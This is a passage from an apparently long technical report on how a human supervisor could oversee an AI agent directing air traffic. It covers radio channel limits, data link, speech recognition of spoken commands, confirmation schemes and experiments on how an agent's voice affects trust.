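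It also reduces radio congestion. In the Kansas City recordings, someone was talking 35% of the time on average, and 64% of the time in the busiest hour. People talked over or blocked almost 2% of transmissions. The channel was busiest during bad weather and heavy traffic, when pilots most need to make requests.

The agent could combine the two methods, using data link for radio frequency changes and speech for instructions about height, heading and speed. Half of the controllers' instructions were to change frequency, usually because the aircraft was entering another sector, and these accounted for eight of the nine wrong readbacks. A supervisor learns little from hearing them, and would still hear the commands that keep aircraft apart. Lennertz and colleagues estimate that frequency changes and the calls crews make on joining a new sector occupied the channel for about 20% of the time,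 so this could free a substantial amount of channel time.

### Six commands a minute

Only one station can usefully transmit at a time, which limits how many commands an agent can speak:

*N* = 60(1 − *u*) / (*i* + *r* + *g*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *N* is the maximum number of commands a minute.
- *i* is the length of the instruction in seconds.
- *r* is the length of the readback in seconds.
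- *g* is the total length of the gaps between and after them in seconds.
- *u* is the share of time that other messages use.

If the instruction, readback and gaps take 10 seconds and there are no other messages, the agent can issue at most six commands a minute. If other messages use 20% of the time, the limit falls to 4.8. The full descent clearance for BIGJET 347 takes about 11 seconds and its readback nearly as long, so with two seconds of gaps the agent could issue only about 2.5 such clearances a minute.

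Ten seconds is a reasonable estimate for a short command. In the Kansas City recordings, an average of eight seconds passed between the start of a frequency-change instruction and the start of the reply, although a few very slow replies raised the average.

Human controllers issue far fewer than six commands a minute. The Kansas City controllers issued about two clearances or instructions a minute, and those in Cardosi's study about 1.3. An agent that controlled traffic in a similar way would rarely reach the limit, but one that made constant small corrections would reach it quickly. That agent might still look capable in Bluebird's simulator, which allows simultaneous text commands.

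The limit matters most when several aircraft need instructions at once. If five need new headings, the fifth instruction starts 40 seconds after the first. In that time, an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 5 nautical miles, which is the horizontal separation that NATS trainees must maintain. The agent would have to give the most urgent instruction first and plan far enough ahead to avoid such queues.

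Data link could send all five instructions together, although each exchange takes longer than it does by voice. *NextGen Flight Deck Data Comm* (Lennertz, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 2012) reviews studies in which a typical exchange took about 10 seconds by voice and 20 by data link. At those speeds, data link would finish sooner than voice with three or more aircraft. At the 49-second average of the early Maastricht trials, it would not match voice until about five aircraft were involved.

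The same delay gives the supervisor about ten seconds to find the aircraft and consider the new level before the next command. She hears the commands one at a time, and hears each again in the readback. If an agent sent five text clearances in one second, she would have to work through them after the crews had received them. Bainbridge wanted computers to decide at a rate that operators could follow, and a radio channel limits an agent to issuing decisions at about that rate. The agent may still decide by a method the supervisor can't follow, and it can revise its plans thousands of times between transmissions.

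This protection weakens if one person supervises several sectors to save staff. Suppose she listens to two channels, each busy 35% of the time. If the conversations are independent, both will be busy at once about 12% of the time (0.35 × 0.35). If both were as busy as the busiest hour in Kansas City, they would overlap 41% of the time. She would have to delay one channel, read a transcript, or miss some commands.

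### Software that listens too

Software can listen to a shared channel just as people can. *Towards Digital Assistance in Air Traffic Control* presents DIALOG, an assistant that monitors conversations between controllers and pilots. When a pilot makes a request, such as for a different level, one part of DIALOG identifies it and gathers the information the controller needs to answer. Another part estimates the controller's workload from physiological measurements, and a third uses that estimate to select what help to give and how to present it.

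DIALOG helps a controller who is still making the decisions, but the same approach could help someone supervising an agent. If a pilot asked for a lower level, the assistant could show the supervisor the traffic below before the agent answered, so that she had the relevant facts when she heard its decision. It could also be useful for the assistant to adapt to her workload, provided it did not take a low workload reading as proof that she had attention to spare.

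Other listening systems do simpler jobs. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management* (Helmke and Ohneiser, 2024), a collection of research articles, describes software that highlights the aircraft whose crew is speaking. This would help a supervisor match what she hears to the right aircraft. Other software fills in an aircraft's radar label from the controller's spoken command. In trials, it cut the time controllers spent clicking to maintain the labels by a factor of more than 30.

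Researchers at DLR and at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, have also investigated software that detects wrong readbacks. Such a program could check every exchange between an agent and a crew without the lapses that boredom causes in people. It should be separate from the agent, since an agent that misrecognised a readback would probably make the same mistake on a second check. Its usefulness would depend on recognition accuracy and on how many false alarms it raised.

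### Combining speech with a written record

A designer can divide a clearance and its readback between speech and text in several ways. In each of them, the supervisor has a written record whenever the agent uses data link.

| Design | What the supervisor hears | Written record | What other crews hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio command and readback | The command and the reply | No | The command and the reply |
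| Radio command and readback, with a data link copy | The command and the reply | Yes | The command and the reply |
| Data link command, spoken readback | The reply | Yes | The reply |
| Data link command, spoken copy for the supervisor | A report of the command | Yes | Nothing |
| Data link command, scrolling log | Nothing | Yes | Nothing |

A spoken copy that only the supervisor hears has the same problem as a separate report, because the crew acts on the text, not the copy. Other crews also lose the party line. A scrolling log like the one Procter and colleagues used has the same drawbacks, so it would work better alongside radio speech than in place of it.

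The closest experiments on spoken copies tested pilots receiving their own clearances. In the 2012 experiment by Lennertz and colleagues, 32 pilots flew a Cessna simulator with data link text alone and with a synthetic voice reading the text aloud. They spent less time looking down at the message screen with the voice. The voice may also have stopped some pilots from acting too early on a clearance that applied only later in the flight.

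The experimenters also had a live controller cancel a clearance before it appeared on the pilot's screen. Pilots were no more likely to ignore the controller when the synthetic voice then read out the cancelled clearance. This is reassuring for a supervisor who overrules an agent by radio while one of the agent's messages is still on the way, although each pilot faced the situation only once.

Earlier comparisons gave conflicting results on whether adding speech to text helps. Helleberg and Wickens had 15 flight instructors receive instructions as text, synthetic speech or both, and found that text alone gave the most accurate communication. In a 2008 experiment by Lancaster and Casali, text alone produced the worst performance. Lennertz and colleagues suggest that better synthetic speech may explain the difference.

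Data link with a spoken readback did surprisingly well among the mixed designs in the experiment by Shelton and colleagues. On ordinary flights, crews gave it an average NASA-TLX workload score of 24, compared with 43 for data link with full speech and 54 for data link alone. They also rated their situation awareness highest with it. Shelton and colleagues estimated that it cut radio chatter by about half compared with speaking both the clearance and the reply.

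This design also lets a supervisor hear what the aircraft actually received, even if the agent's log is wrong, because the readback comes from the crew. If the agent logged 170 but sent 160, the crew would read back 160. However, she would hear the mistake later than if the agent had spoken the clearance itself, perhaps too late to stop the crew from starting the descent. In one data link experiment cited by Lennertz and colleagues, crews often began changing the flight controls before they replied.

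## Giving the agent spoken commands

A supervisor who hears an agent clear an aircraft to the wrong level has to correct the error. She can radio the crew herself, but the agent may then keep planning around the old clearance. If she tells the agent instead, it can give the crew the right level and adjust its plans for the other traffic. Speaking lets her keep her eyes on the radar, provided the software understands her.

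Most of the evidence on whether spoken commands would work comes from software that listens to air traffic controllers talking to pilots and fills in the aircraft's label on the radar screen. If this software mishears, the label is wrong, but the crew still acts on what the controller said. An agent that acted on a misheard command would give the aircraft the wrong clearance.

### From sound to clearance

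Suppose the agent has left BIGJET 347 at flight level 210 for too long, and the supervisor says "BIGJET three four seven, descend flight level one seven zero." Ohneiser (2026), in *Multimodal Human Machine Interaction Technologies at Controller Working Positions*, describes software that DLR and its partners have built for turning such speech into commands. With an agent at the end of the chain, the steps would be:

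1. **Audio.** The supervisor holds down a switch while she talks, which marks where the command starts and ends. Without a switch, software has to find the speech in a continuous recording and work out who is speaking. The agent would need its own switch, separate from the radio's, so that crews didn't hear commands meant for it.
2. **Words.** A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. It uses a dictionary, a model of how words sound, and a model of which words tend to follow each other in air traffic speech.
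3. **Command.** Another program picks out the callsign (BIGJET 347), the type of command (descend), the value (170) and the unit (flight level). European air traffic organisations have agreed on a standard format for this step, with more than 120 types of command.
4. **Plausibility check.** The software looks for commands that make no sense, such as two opposite headings for one aircraft.
5. **Confirmation.** The supervisor sees or hears what the software understood, and can correct it.
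6. **Execution.** The agent sends the clearance and the crew reads it back.

The software also uses the list of aircraft in the sector to identify callsigns. A controller may shorten "Austrian four five two Romeo" to "four five two Romeo", and the program can fill in the rest from the list. If the recogniser outputs "four five three Romeo" and no aircraft on the list has that callsign, the program can choose the closest match. *ATCCaps* (2026), which presents a collection of recordings for callsign recognition, cites several earlier systems that use surveillance data in similar ways.

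Flight data also help the software predict commands. An aircraft about to land is more likely to be told to descend than to climb. In simulations of controllers running several airport towers remotely, about 7.5% of the commands were not among those the software predicted. A supervisor's commands to an agent may be harder to predict, because she will often speak up when the agent has misjudged the situation.

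DLR's program for the third step follows written rules. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) instead uses a large language model whose output must follow a fixed format. This ensures that the command is well formed, but it can still contain the wrong number.

An agent could make the plausibility check much stronger by simulating the result, as Mallard does with its own remedies. If the software heard 160, the simulation would show BIGJET 347 descending to the level of the crossing aircraft. If it heard 180, the simulation would show nothing wrong, and only the supervisor could tell that she had said something else. The agent should query a suspicious command rather than refuse it, because she may know, for instance, that another controller has just agreed to move the crossing aircraft.

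### Counting words and counting commands

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of words the recognizer replaced, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number the person said. Every word counts equally, so the measure is a poor guide to safety. Suppose the supervisor says, in 15 words, "Okay, um, BIGJET three four seven, please descend to flight level one seven zero, thanks."

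| What the software hears | Word error rate | Resulting command |
|---|---|---|
| "BIGJET three four seven descend flight level one seven zero" | 5/15 = 33% | Correct |
| "Okay um BIGJET three four seven please descend to flight level one six zero thanks" | 1/15 = 7% | Sends the aircraft to the crossing traffic's level |

The command recognition rate is the share of commands that the software gets right in every part. A single wrong digit makes the whole command wrong, but a missing "please" doesn't matter. Ohneiser also reports an error rate, for commands the software gets wrong, and a rejection rate, for those it fails to extract. After a rejection, the supervisor has to repeat herself, whereas an error can make an aircraft move in a way she didn't intend.

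A recogniser can get more commands right than its word error rate suggests. The descent command depends on eight words: "BIGJET", "descend" and six digits. If a recogniser with a word error rate of 2.3% made its mistakes at random, it would get all eight right about 83% of the time (0.977⁸). Yet in recordings from Vienna and Prague with that same word error rate, DLR's software correctly recognised 96.5% of almost 13,000 commands. Some of the errors presumably fell on words that didn't affect the command, and the traffic data helped to correct others.

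When given a perfect transcript of the recordings, the program recognised 98.8% of the commands. It got the other 1.2% wrong or missed them because it misinterpreted the words, so perfect speech recognition would not have prevented these errors.

### The radar-label trials

DLR and its partners have tested speech understanding with working controllers in several simulated settings:

| Setting | Controllers | Commands recognised |
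|---|---|---|
| Düsseldorf approach | About 12 | Over 95% |
| Prague approach, with a commercial recogniser | 6 | 31% to 82%, depending on the controller |
| Vienna approach | 12 | 92.5% |
| Several airport towers run remotely | 10 | 82.9% |
| Taxiing and parking areas at Frankfurt | 14 | 91.8% |

The Düsseldorf trials were the earliest, and Ohneiser explains that later systems had worse results partly because they had a harder job. They had to handle units, conditions such as "when passing flight level 100", corrections in mid-sentence, and commands to several aircraft in one transmission. Many of the earlier figures also came from running the software on complete recordings, and live results are usually a few percentage points lower.

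The Vienna trials, reported in *Safety and Workload Benefits of Automatic Speech Understanding for Radar Label Updates* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2024), give the fullest picture of what controllers gained from speech support. The trials compared it with the ordinary procedure, in which controllers give each clearance by radio and then enter it into the aircraft's label with a mouse. With speech support, the software makes the entry and the controller checks it.

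The software got 2.4% of the commands wrong, but the labels were still more accurate than when busy people filled them in by hand. According to Ohneiser, the share of label entries that were wrong or missing fell from 11% to 4%. Ahrenhold and colleagues report a twofold improvement in their article on the trials, which appears in the collection by Helmke and Ohneiser.

Controllers also had more attention to spare. They did better on a side task they did only when traffic allowed, and their NASA-TLX workload scores fell, though the fall was only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04). Speech support almost eliminated clicking, but the time saved was more than a third once the researchers counted the time spent checking the software's entries, so most of the remaining work was checking.

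In the Düsseldorf trials, the average workload score was 87.0 when controllers entered everything by mouse and 74.2 when they used the mouse only to correct the software. It was 78.5 when they made corrections on a touchscreen, although they then left fewer errors in the labels and finished a side task 15% faster. Aircraft spent an average of 77 seconds less in the approach area when controllers had speech support. Ohneiser attributes this to speech support freeing attention for planning.

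An agent's supervisor would save less work than the controllers in these trials, who were already saying every clearance and used the software to avoid typing it as well. If the agent gives most of the clearances, the supervisor has far less typing to avoid, and the case for spoken commands depends on whether she can intervene faster by voice than by mouse, which the label trials did not measure.

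The technology is moving towards regular use. SESAR JU, which runs Europe's air traffic research programme, reports that the German company EML Speech Technology has licensed DLR's software and that Frankfurt's ground controllers are the first planned users. They would use it to keep their systems up to date while still controlling the traffic themselves.

### Accents, noise, odd wording and delay

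The commercial recogniser tested on Prague approach control recognised 82% of one controller's commands but only 31% of another's. An average would hide this difference, even though the second controller could hardly use the system. Tests of spoken agent control should therefore report results for each supervisor, along with the mix of accents.

Speech recognisers improve when developers train them on more varied speech, but recordings from real control rooms are scarce and expensive to transcribe. Wüstenbecker, Ohneiser and Kleinert (2026), in *Can YouTube Stream Recordings Improve Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control?*, collected over 2,000 hours of video in which hobbyists play controllers and pilots online, set in the airspace of 17 countries. They had three recognisers transcribe the speech and a language model merge the transcripts. A manual check of two hours of the transcribed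 speech found word error rates of 10.2% for controllers and 18.3% for pilots.

They then trained a small recogniser on these transcripts alone. Its word error rate on recordings of real air traffic was 21.1%, compared with 35.6% for published systems trained on smaller sets of hand-made transcripts. That is a large improvement, but an error rate of about one word in five is still far too high for an agent that acts on spoken commands. DLR's much lower rates came from systems adapted to a particular control centre.

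A supervisor speaking to an agent would be in a quiet room with a good microphone, which is an advantage over pilots, who speak from noisy cockpits over a radio link. When DLR ran its speech recognition software in an Icelandic control centre with six controllers, the word error rate was 5% for controllers and 10% for pilots.

She would still vary her wording. Helmke and Ohneiser note that people may call British Airways flight 486 "Speedbird four eight six", "British Airways four eight six", "Speedbird forty-eight six" or just "Speedbird six". Waypoints also cause problems because many have invented names that rarely occur in training data. In the same collection, Chen and colleagues compared word frequencies in American and European air traffic speech and concluded that models built for one region would not work well in the other. According to DLR's *SELF-MADE-ATC*, adapting and maintaining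 these systems can be slow and expensive. The project is developing a way to automate this work.

Fixed phrases would make the supervisor's commands easier to recognise, and controllers already know these phrases. But a supervisor may well abandon them in an urgent conflict, so developers need to test the system with hurried and untidy speech.

Faster software may be less accurate. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* uses a language model with 7 billion parameters when the system runs live and one with 27 billion to analyse recordings afterwards, because the smaller model responds sooner. For an agent, the delay that matters runs from when the supervisor starts speaking to when the crew receives the clearance. It includes her sentence, the processing, any confirmation and the agent's transmission, and the processing may be the shortest part.

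### Confirming a command

A confirmation step lets some of the remaining errors through. The number of wrong commands that the agent carries out each hour is:

*W* = *n* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Here *n* is the number of commands an hour, *e* is the share that the software gets wrong, and *c* is the share of those errors that the supervisor catches. For example, if the software misrecognised 2% of commands, close to the Vienna figure, and the supervisor caught 90% of the errors, 0.2% of commands would be wrong and uncaught. At 200 commands an hour, the agent would carry out 0.4 wrong commands an hour, or one every two and a half hours.

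A person would give that many commands only if she were directing all the traffic through the agent. The controllers in the Kansas City recordings issued about 120 an hour. A supervisor who stepped in ten times an hour would let through one wrong command every 50 hours, although her commands might matter more than most.

The result depends heavily on her catching 90% of the errors. If she caught only half, two of the 200 commands each hour would still be wrong. Controllers in the two American radio studies caught 31 of 36 wrong readbacks, or 86%, so 90% is plausible for a spoken check. The Vienna trials are less encouraging. The software failed to recognise 7.5% of commands correctly, and 4% of the label entries ended up wrong or missing. If both figures cover the same commands, controllers corrected only about half of the failures. They might take more care if an aircraft were going to act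 on the entry.

Ohneiser describes several ways to confirm what the software has understood:

- **A click.** In the Vienna trials, controllers clicked a tick to accept a value or a cross to reject it. In earlier trials, controllers had said they did not want to click every time, because most of the entries were right.
- **A time limit.** In the remote tower trials, the system accepted a command after ten seconds unless the controller corrected it.
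- **A glance.** An eye tracker checks whether the controller has looked at the new value. If she hasn't, the display highlights it more strongly and may finally discard it. Two German controllers tried this, and it worked technically.

These methods work better for labels than for live commands. If the supervisor makes no correction for ten seconds, she may agree, or she may be looking at something else. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 1.25 nautical miles in that time. An eye tracker can show that she looked at "160", but not that she noticed it should have been "170".

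The agent could instead repeat the command aloud, as a pilot would. Saying "BIGJET three four seven, descend one seven zero" takes about five seconds at the radio manual's maximum speaking speed. The supervisor is already used to listening for errors in a readback, and listening leaves her eyes free. The agent could also show the value beside the aircraft as it speaks, in case she misses the words.

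Whether a command should wait for confirmation depends on what a mishearing would cost and what the delay would cost. The DLR trials dealt with records and not with an agent's actions, so the following scheme is reasoning and not a tested design:

| Command | If the agent mishears it | If it waits | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | It may pause for no reason | Another wrong clearance may go out | Obey at once, then report |
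| "BIGJET 347, stop descent" | The wrong aircraft may level off | BIGJET 347 may reach the crossing traffic | Send at once and listen to the readback |
| "BIGJET 347, descend flight level 170" | The aircraft may go to the wrong level | Usually little harm | Repeat back and wait for approval |
| "Take over all traffic below flight level 200" | It may control aircraft it shouldn't | Little harm | Repeat back and wait for a clear "yes" |

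"Stop" needs a careful definition because aircraft can't halt in the air. The safest definition is probably that the agent issues no new clearances and the aircraft continue with the ones they have. This works well if the agent follows the NATS rule that clearances must keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow. If the agent instead relied on giving an instruction two minutes later to stop a descent, "stop" could cause a collision, so the agent would have to tell the supervisor at once which aircraft still needed an instruction.

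The recogniser might also miss the word "stop", and asking the supervisor to repeat it would lose time. A physical button would let her stop the agent without relying on speech recognition. Restarting is less urgent, so the system can ask her to confirm that command first.

Splitting a command between speech and another form of input could prevent some errors. Ohneiser and colleagues built TriControl, a prototype that combines gaze, hand gestures and speech. Eye tracking worked well for choosing an aircraft, but poorly for picking a value or a type of command from a long list. A supervisor might look at BIGJET 347 and say only "descend one seven zero", so the speech recogniser would not have to identify the callsign. But if she had already looked away to a crossing aircraft, the command would go to that one, so the display would have to mark the selected aircraft clearly.

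### Calling a play

A supervisor who has to specify every flight level and heading is doing much of the agent's work. She could instead name a plan, which researchers call a play, and let the agent fill in the details. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Russell and colleagues define a play as a plan for reaching a goal that also sets out what the automation and the operator will each do.

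For BIGJET 347, the supervisor might call "pass behind". The agent would identify the crossing aircraft, choose a heading and decide when to turn BIGJET 347 back, while the supervisor would coordinate with the next sector. Software can recognise a short list of distinct play names more easily than a string of digits. But mishearing a play could lead to several wrong clearances, so the agent should state its full plan ("BIGJET 347 right heading 120, behind the traffic at 160") before it starts.

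Brandt and colleagues tested plays in a simulated ground station at NASA. Four airline dispatchers and two pilots each worked through two scenarios of about 50 minutes, with about 40 aircraft and six unusual events. They warned crews who had strayed from their route or missed an alert, and found new routes or airports for flights affected by weather, system failures or medical emergencies. A planning program suggested where to divert. Participants had plays and a more open version of the planner in one scenario, and neither in the other.

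When an operator called a play, an electronic checklist showed the steps. The planner displayed the reasons for each suggested airport and how heavily it had weighted factors such as weather and distance. Pilots had found its numerical output misleading, so the researchers replaced the numbers with ordinary words. A precise score can make one airport look clearly better when the difference means little. Words such as "good" and "poor" avoid this and are easier to follow when spoken, but they can hide a real difference between two airports with the same rating.

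Operators could change the weights and see how the suggestions changed, so communication ran both ways. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the planner scores each of two airports out of 10 for a passenger who has fallen ill. The real planner considers more factors.

| | Medical care | Distance | Total with equal weights | Total with 70% on medical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport A | 5 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
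| Airport B | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

The planner first suggests Airport A because it is closer. If a doctor on board says that the passenger is stable but needs a specialist, the operator can raise the weight on medical care, and the planner then suggests Airport B. She doesn't have to reject the advice and replan by herself, and the new weight gives the planner her reason for disagreeing.

All the average ratings favoured the new tools. Participants were more confident in their choice of airport with them (an average of 7.8, compared with 6.3), and one commented that no dispatcher would be comfortable making a decision "without knowing why". These ratings from six people show that the design was worth pursuing. They don't show that anyone chose better airports, and because the tools were tested together, they can't show how much the plays contributed.

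Participants did not always understand what a play was meant to achieve. The plays also needed branches for when circumstances changed, and a more flexible division of work between person and machine. Participants liked the spoken and visual announcements but thought there were too many.

Voice control "did not work well", in the researchers' words, and needed better recognition and a wider range of accepted phrases. The favourable ratings are therefore evidence for directing automation with plays, but not for calling the plays by voice.

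### What speaking does for the speaker

Giving commands aloud might help the supervisor even if it doesn't help the agent. Workers on Japanese railways and in other industries use a practice called *shisa kanko*, or pointing and calling, in which they point at a signal or instrument and say its state aloud. Shinohara and colleagues (2013), cited by Bogg, explain that the practice makes people control each step deliberately, so they work more slowly and make fewer mistakes.

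Bogg's second experiment tested whether speaking to an agent would have a similar effect. He used the coloured squares from his first experiment, at the playbook level, where the person chooses the squares and the agent clears them. Twenty-six university staff and students took part, none with air traffic experience. In the quiet trial they chose squares with the keyboard, and the agent said nothing. In the speaking trial they gave commands such as "add one red", and the agent replied "acknowledge, adding one red large". It also gave spoken warnings and advice.

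Each trial had six SAGAT stops. At three of them, participants had to recall facts about the squares, such as colour, size and speed. At the other three, they had to pick the correct picture of the screen from four.

| Share answered correctly | Quiet | Speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the square chosen most recently | 22% | 38% |
| Facts about squares not yet chosen | 14% | 11% |
| Colour (spoken by person and agent) | 32% | 42% |
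| Size (spoken by the agent only) | 18% | 24% |
| All recall questions | 13% | 17% |
| Choosing the correct picture | 84% | 86% |

Recall of the latest square rose by more than two thirds. Participants remembered no more about distance, speed, reward or penalty, which nobody had mentioned. Their recall of squares not yet chosen fell slightly, but this could be due to chance. Bogg suggests that speaking may even mask things left unsaid, and calls for further research. Such masking would be a serious problem in air traffic control, where the next conflict often involves an aircraft that nobody has talked about for a while.

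Participants recognised pictures equally well in both trials. Bogg infers that people already knew where the squares were and that speech turned some of this knowledge into facts they could state. But scores in the quiet trial were so high that there was little room for improvement.

People also worked more slowly when they spoke. They cleared fewer squares, earned fewer points, and gave priority to large squares near the boundary, which carried the biggest penalties. Bogg interprets this as more cautious behaviour, much like the effect of pointing and calling. But speaking took longer than pressing a key, which may have let the squares drift closer to the boundary and forced people to deal with the most urgent ones. Squares did get closer to the boundary before participants cleared them, which would be surprising if speaking made people work more safely.

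The second experiment can't isolate the effect of speaking, because the agent's voice was on only in the speaking trial. Bogg argues that his first experiment ruled out the agent's voice as a cause, since the voice did not improve recall there, but that test of recall had largely failed. Recall of size also improved in the second experiment, although only the agent mentioned size, so hearing the agent probably accounts for part of the gain. Participants also had to name the colour when they spoke but not when they typed, and typing "one red" might also have helped them remember the colour.

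Bogg again counted each minute of play as a separate case, so the performance figures have the same weakness as those in his first experiment. A better test would have people speak or type the same words to an agent that either answered aloud or stayed silent.

Pointing and calling also differs from giving commands in what the person says. A train driver calls out a signal whether or not she has to act on it, whereas Bogg's participants named only the squares they had chosen. A supervisor who speaks only to correct the agent will say very little on a quiet shift, when she is most likely to lose track of the traffic. She could follow the railway practice more closely by calling out, off the radio, the aircraft that matter before the agent acts, for example "BIGJET 347 at 210, crossing traffic at 160". The agent could compare her description with its own data and query any difference, but the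 calls would take time, and she might come to make them as automatically as Bainbridge's operators wrote numbers in their logs.

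## How a voice changes trust, and whether its account is true

People may agree more with an agent that speaks its advice than with one that shows the same advice on a screen, as they seemed to with risky suggestions in Bogg's first experiment. But the voice may not help them judge whether the advice is good.

Overtrust means relying on an agent more than its reliability warrants. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the agent's actual reliability. People's stated trust can differ from their behavior. Bogg cites a 2001 study by Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang, who observed that people may distrust automated advice and still take it, because a diagnosis made with help seems better than one made without it.

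### A car called Iris

A driving experiment suggests that a voice can raise trust even when the machine is no more capable. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put 100 people in a simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, and the rest had a car that could steer and control its own speed. For half of the second group, the car also had a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. The voice explained the car's features and announced what was about to happen. In the unnamed car, the experimenter gave much the same explanations.

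Each person drove for about six minutes and answered a questionnaire. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash the researchers had designed to be unavoidable. The researchers measured the change in each person's heart rate, and students watched videos and rated how startled each person looked.

People in the car named Iris rated it as better at sensing, anticipating and planning than people in the unnamed car rated theirs, although both self-driving cars had the same abilities. They also stayed calmer in the crash and scored about half a standard deviation higher on a combined measure of trust. The two groups' questionnaire answers about trust did not differ significantly, so the combined result depends heavily on how calm people were. Calmness is indirect evidence of trust, since a familiar voice might relax someone who has formed no view of the car's competence.

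The car had a name and gender as well as a voice, so the experiment can't show how much the voice contributed. It also compared a talking car with a talking experimenter, so it provides little evidence about how speech compares with silence.

People blamed Iris and its makers less for the crash than they blamed the unnamed car and its makers. Blaming Iris less was reasonable, because another driver had caused the crash. If a supervisor were equally lenient after an agent's own mistake, she might not look into what caused it. The experiment didn't test this, because the car never made a mistake.

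### Advice about stray drones

Bogg's third experiment tested whether spoken reasons would keep trust in line with reliability. Thirty-six people took part at home on their own computers during the pandemic restrictions of 2020 and 2021. Twelve had worked in aviation, five of them as pilots. More than 70 people had signed up, so those who finished may have been unusually interested in the task.

Participants watched drones cross a map of the English West Midlands and tried to keep unauthorised ones out of restricted airspace, such as the area above a prison. They could try to contact a drone, send a security drone to intercept it, or mark it with a geofence, a boundary on the map that warned other users. A successful contact earned the most points but took about 25 seconds, while a geofence was instant and earned the fewest. Participants lost points for letting an unauthorised drone through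 or intercepting a legal one.

The agent identified each offending drone, worked through a decision tree and recommended an action. Participants gave their orders with a mouse. Each person completed three ten-minute trials in varying order:

- **Silent advice.** The agent's warnings and recommendations appeared as text and graphics.
- **Short spoken advice.** The agent also spoke, taking 6 or 7 seconds for a warning and recommendation.
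- **Spoken advice with reasons.** The spoken warning grew to between 10 and 12 seconds and included a reason, such as "because we have time I recommend we contact it".

These were the results while the agent was working properly:

| Measure | Silent | Short speech | Speech with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Orders given, compared with the number the agent recommended | 141% | 133% | 126% |
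| Average score per drone | 22.4 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
| Average SAGAT score at each stop | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Spoken warnings that people cut off | None to cut off | 65% | 87% |

The voice changed what people did without significantly changing their scores or measured awareness. Someone who followed every recommendation would have averaged 22.5 points per drone. With either voice, people changed their minds less often and interrupted fewer of the agent's attempts to contact a drone. They also lost slightly fewer points to penalties with short speech than with silent advice.

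Trust scores were higher with either voice than with silent advice, and adding reasons made no significant difference. Scores for feeling like a team rose with the voice and rose again when it gave reasons. Thirty-five of the 36 participants preferred a voice. Of the two versions, 17 chose the short one, 13 chose the one with reasons, and the others had no clear preference.

Participants opened a drone's details page less often when the agent spoke, and least often when it gave reasons. Bogg interprets this as a more efficient way of building situation awareness. SAGAT scores stayed level, so people apparently knew as much from fewer look-ups. But people could also use the page to check the agent's advice, because it showed whether a drone was registered and had an approved flight plan, so fewer look-ups could mean that they checked less.

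The effect of the voice is harder to explain because people often interrupted a warning and acted before hearing its recommendation, which came in the last two or three seconds. On average, they heard about 4 seconds of the short warnings and 5 seconds of the longer ones. Bogg thinks they read the recommendation on the screen while the voice was still describing the situation. If so, the rise from 75% to 85% may have happened largely because a sound drew their attention to the text, and a simple tone might have done the same.

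People may have read the reasons as well as heard them, since the messages could also appear in a text window. None of Bogg's three trials gave written reasons without a voice, so the experiment can't show whether reasons need to be spoken.

Bogg again treated each person's responses, roughly 13 per condition, as independent. With the correction used for his first experiment, the rise in uptake with a voice would remain significant if the correlation between a person's responses were 0.2, but not if it were 0.3.

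### When half the advice was wrong

Bogg concludes that spoken reasons "ensured human trust was optimised, preventing over-trust and unsafe behaviour". Part of his evidence is that people who heard reasons still rejected about one recommendation in seven. But every recommendation in that period was correct, so rejecting some of them doesn't show calibrated trust. If it did, people given silent advice, who rejected one in four, would have been the best calibrated.

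The end of the last trial was a better test. After more than 27 minutes of faultless advice, the agent announced a fault in its calculation of drone speeds and suggested that participants review each recommendation carefully. Bogg had not told them that this could happen. In the last few minutes, the agent made recommendations about four drones, and two of the recommendations were wrong.

Each participant encountered the fault in only one condition. Bogg's percentages are consistent with groups of 10 people for silent advice, 15 for short speech and 11 for reasons. He compared their responses with those of other participants who had encountered the same four drones while the agent was reliable.

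| Measure during the fault | Silent | Short speech | Speech with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | No significant change | 72% or 78% | 51% |
| Requests to see drones' flight plans | No significant change | Fell | Rose |
| Errors and penalties | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| People who said their trust had fallen | 7 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 4 of 11 |

The thesis gives both figures for short speech in different places. With either figure, people kept following most of the advice after the agent had warned them about it. They also looked up flight plans less often than people did when the agent was reliable. Both findings are worrying for a spoken interface that doesn't give reasons.

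People who heard reasons became more independent and checked more. Bogg notes that they followed about half the recommendations when half were correct, and treats this as evidence of calibrated trust. But the overall share followed cannot show whether they followed the right half:

*F* = (*r* + *w*) / 2

*C* = (*r* + 1 − *w*) / 2

*F* is the share of all recommendations followed, *r* the share of right ones followed, *w* the share of wrong ones followed, and *C* the share of correct decisions. Both formulas assume equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations. A person who follows all the right recommendations and none of the wrong ones has an *F* of 50% and a *C* of 100%, while a person who tosses a coin each time has the same *F* but a *C* of 50%.

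Bogg's participants seem to have been closer to the coin toss. Their errors and penalties rose as in the other groups. The reasons made participants more cautious, but Bogg acknowledges that they were no better at identifying the correct action.

If a supervisor can't tell good advice from bad, being cautious does little harm when half the advice is wrong, but much more when the agent is reliable. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time. A supervisor who accepts a random half of its advice makes the correct decision only half the time, and still lets half the errors through. Such caution could still be useful if it led her to stop the agent and call for help.

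The caution may have come from the fault warning rather than the reasons. In that condition, the warning was longer and explained that bad data could make the agent misjudge a drone's speed and the time left before it entered restricted airspace. The explanation also gave people something specific to check, because a reason such as "we have time" depends on the drone's speed. However, they had no training in handling such a fault and only a few minutes to learn.

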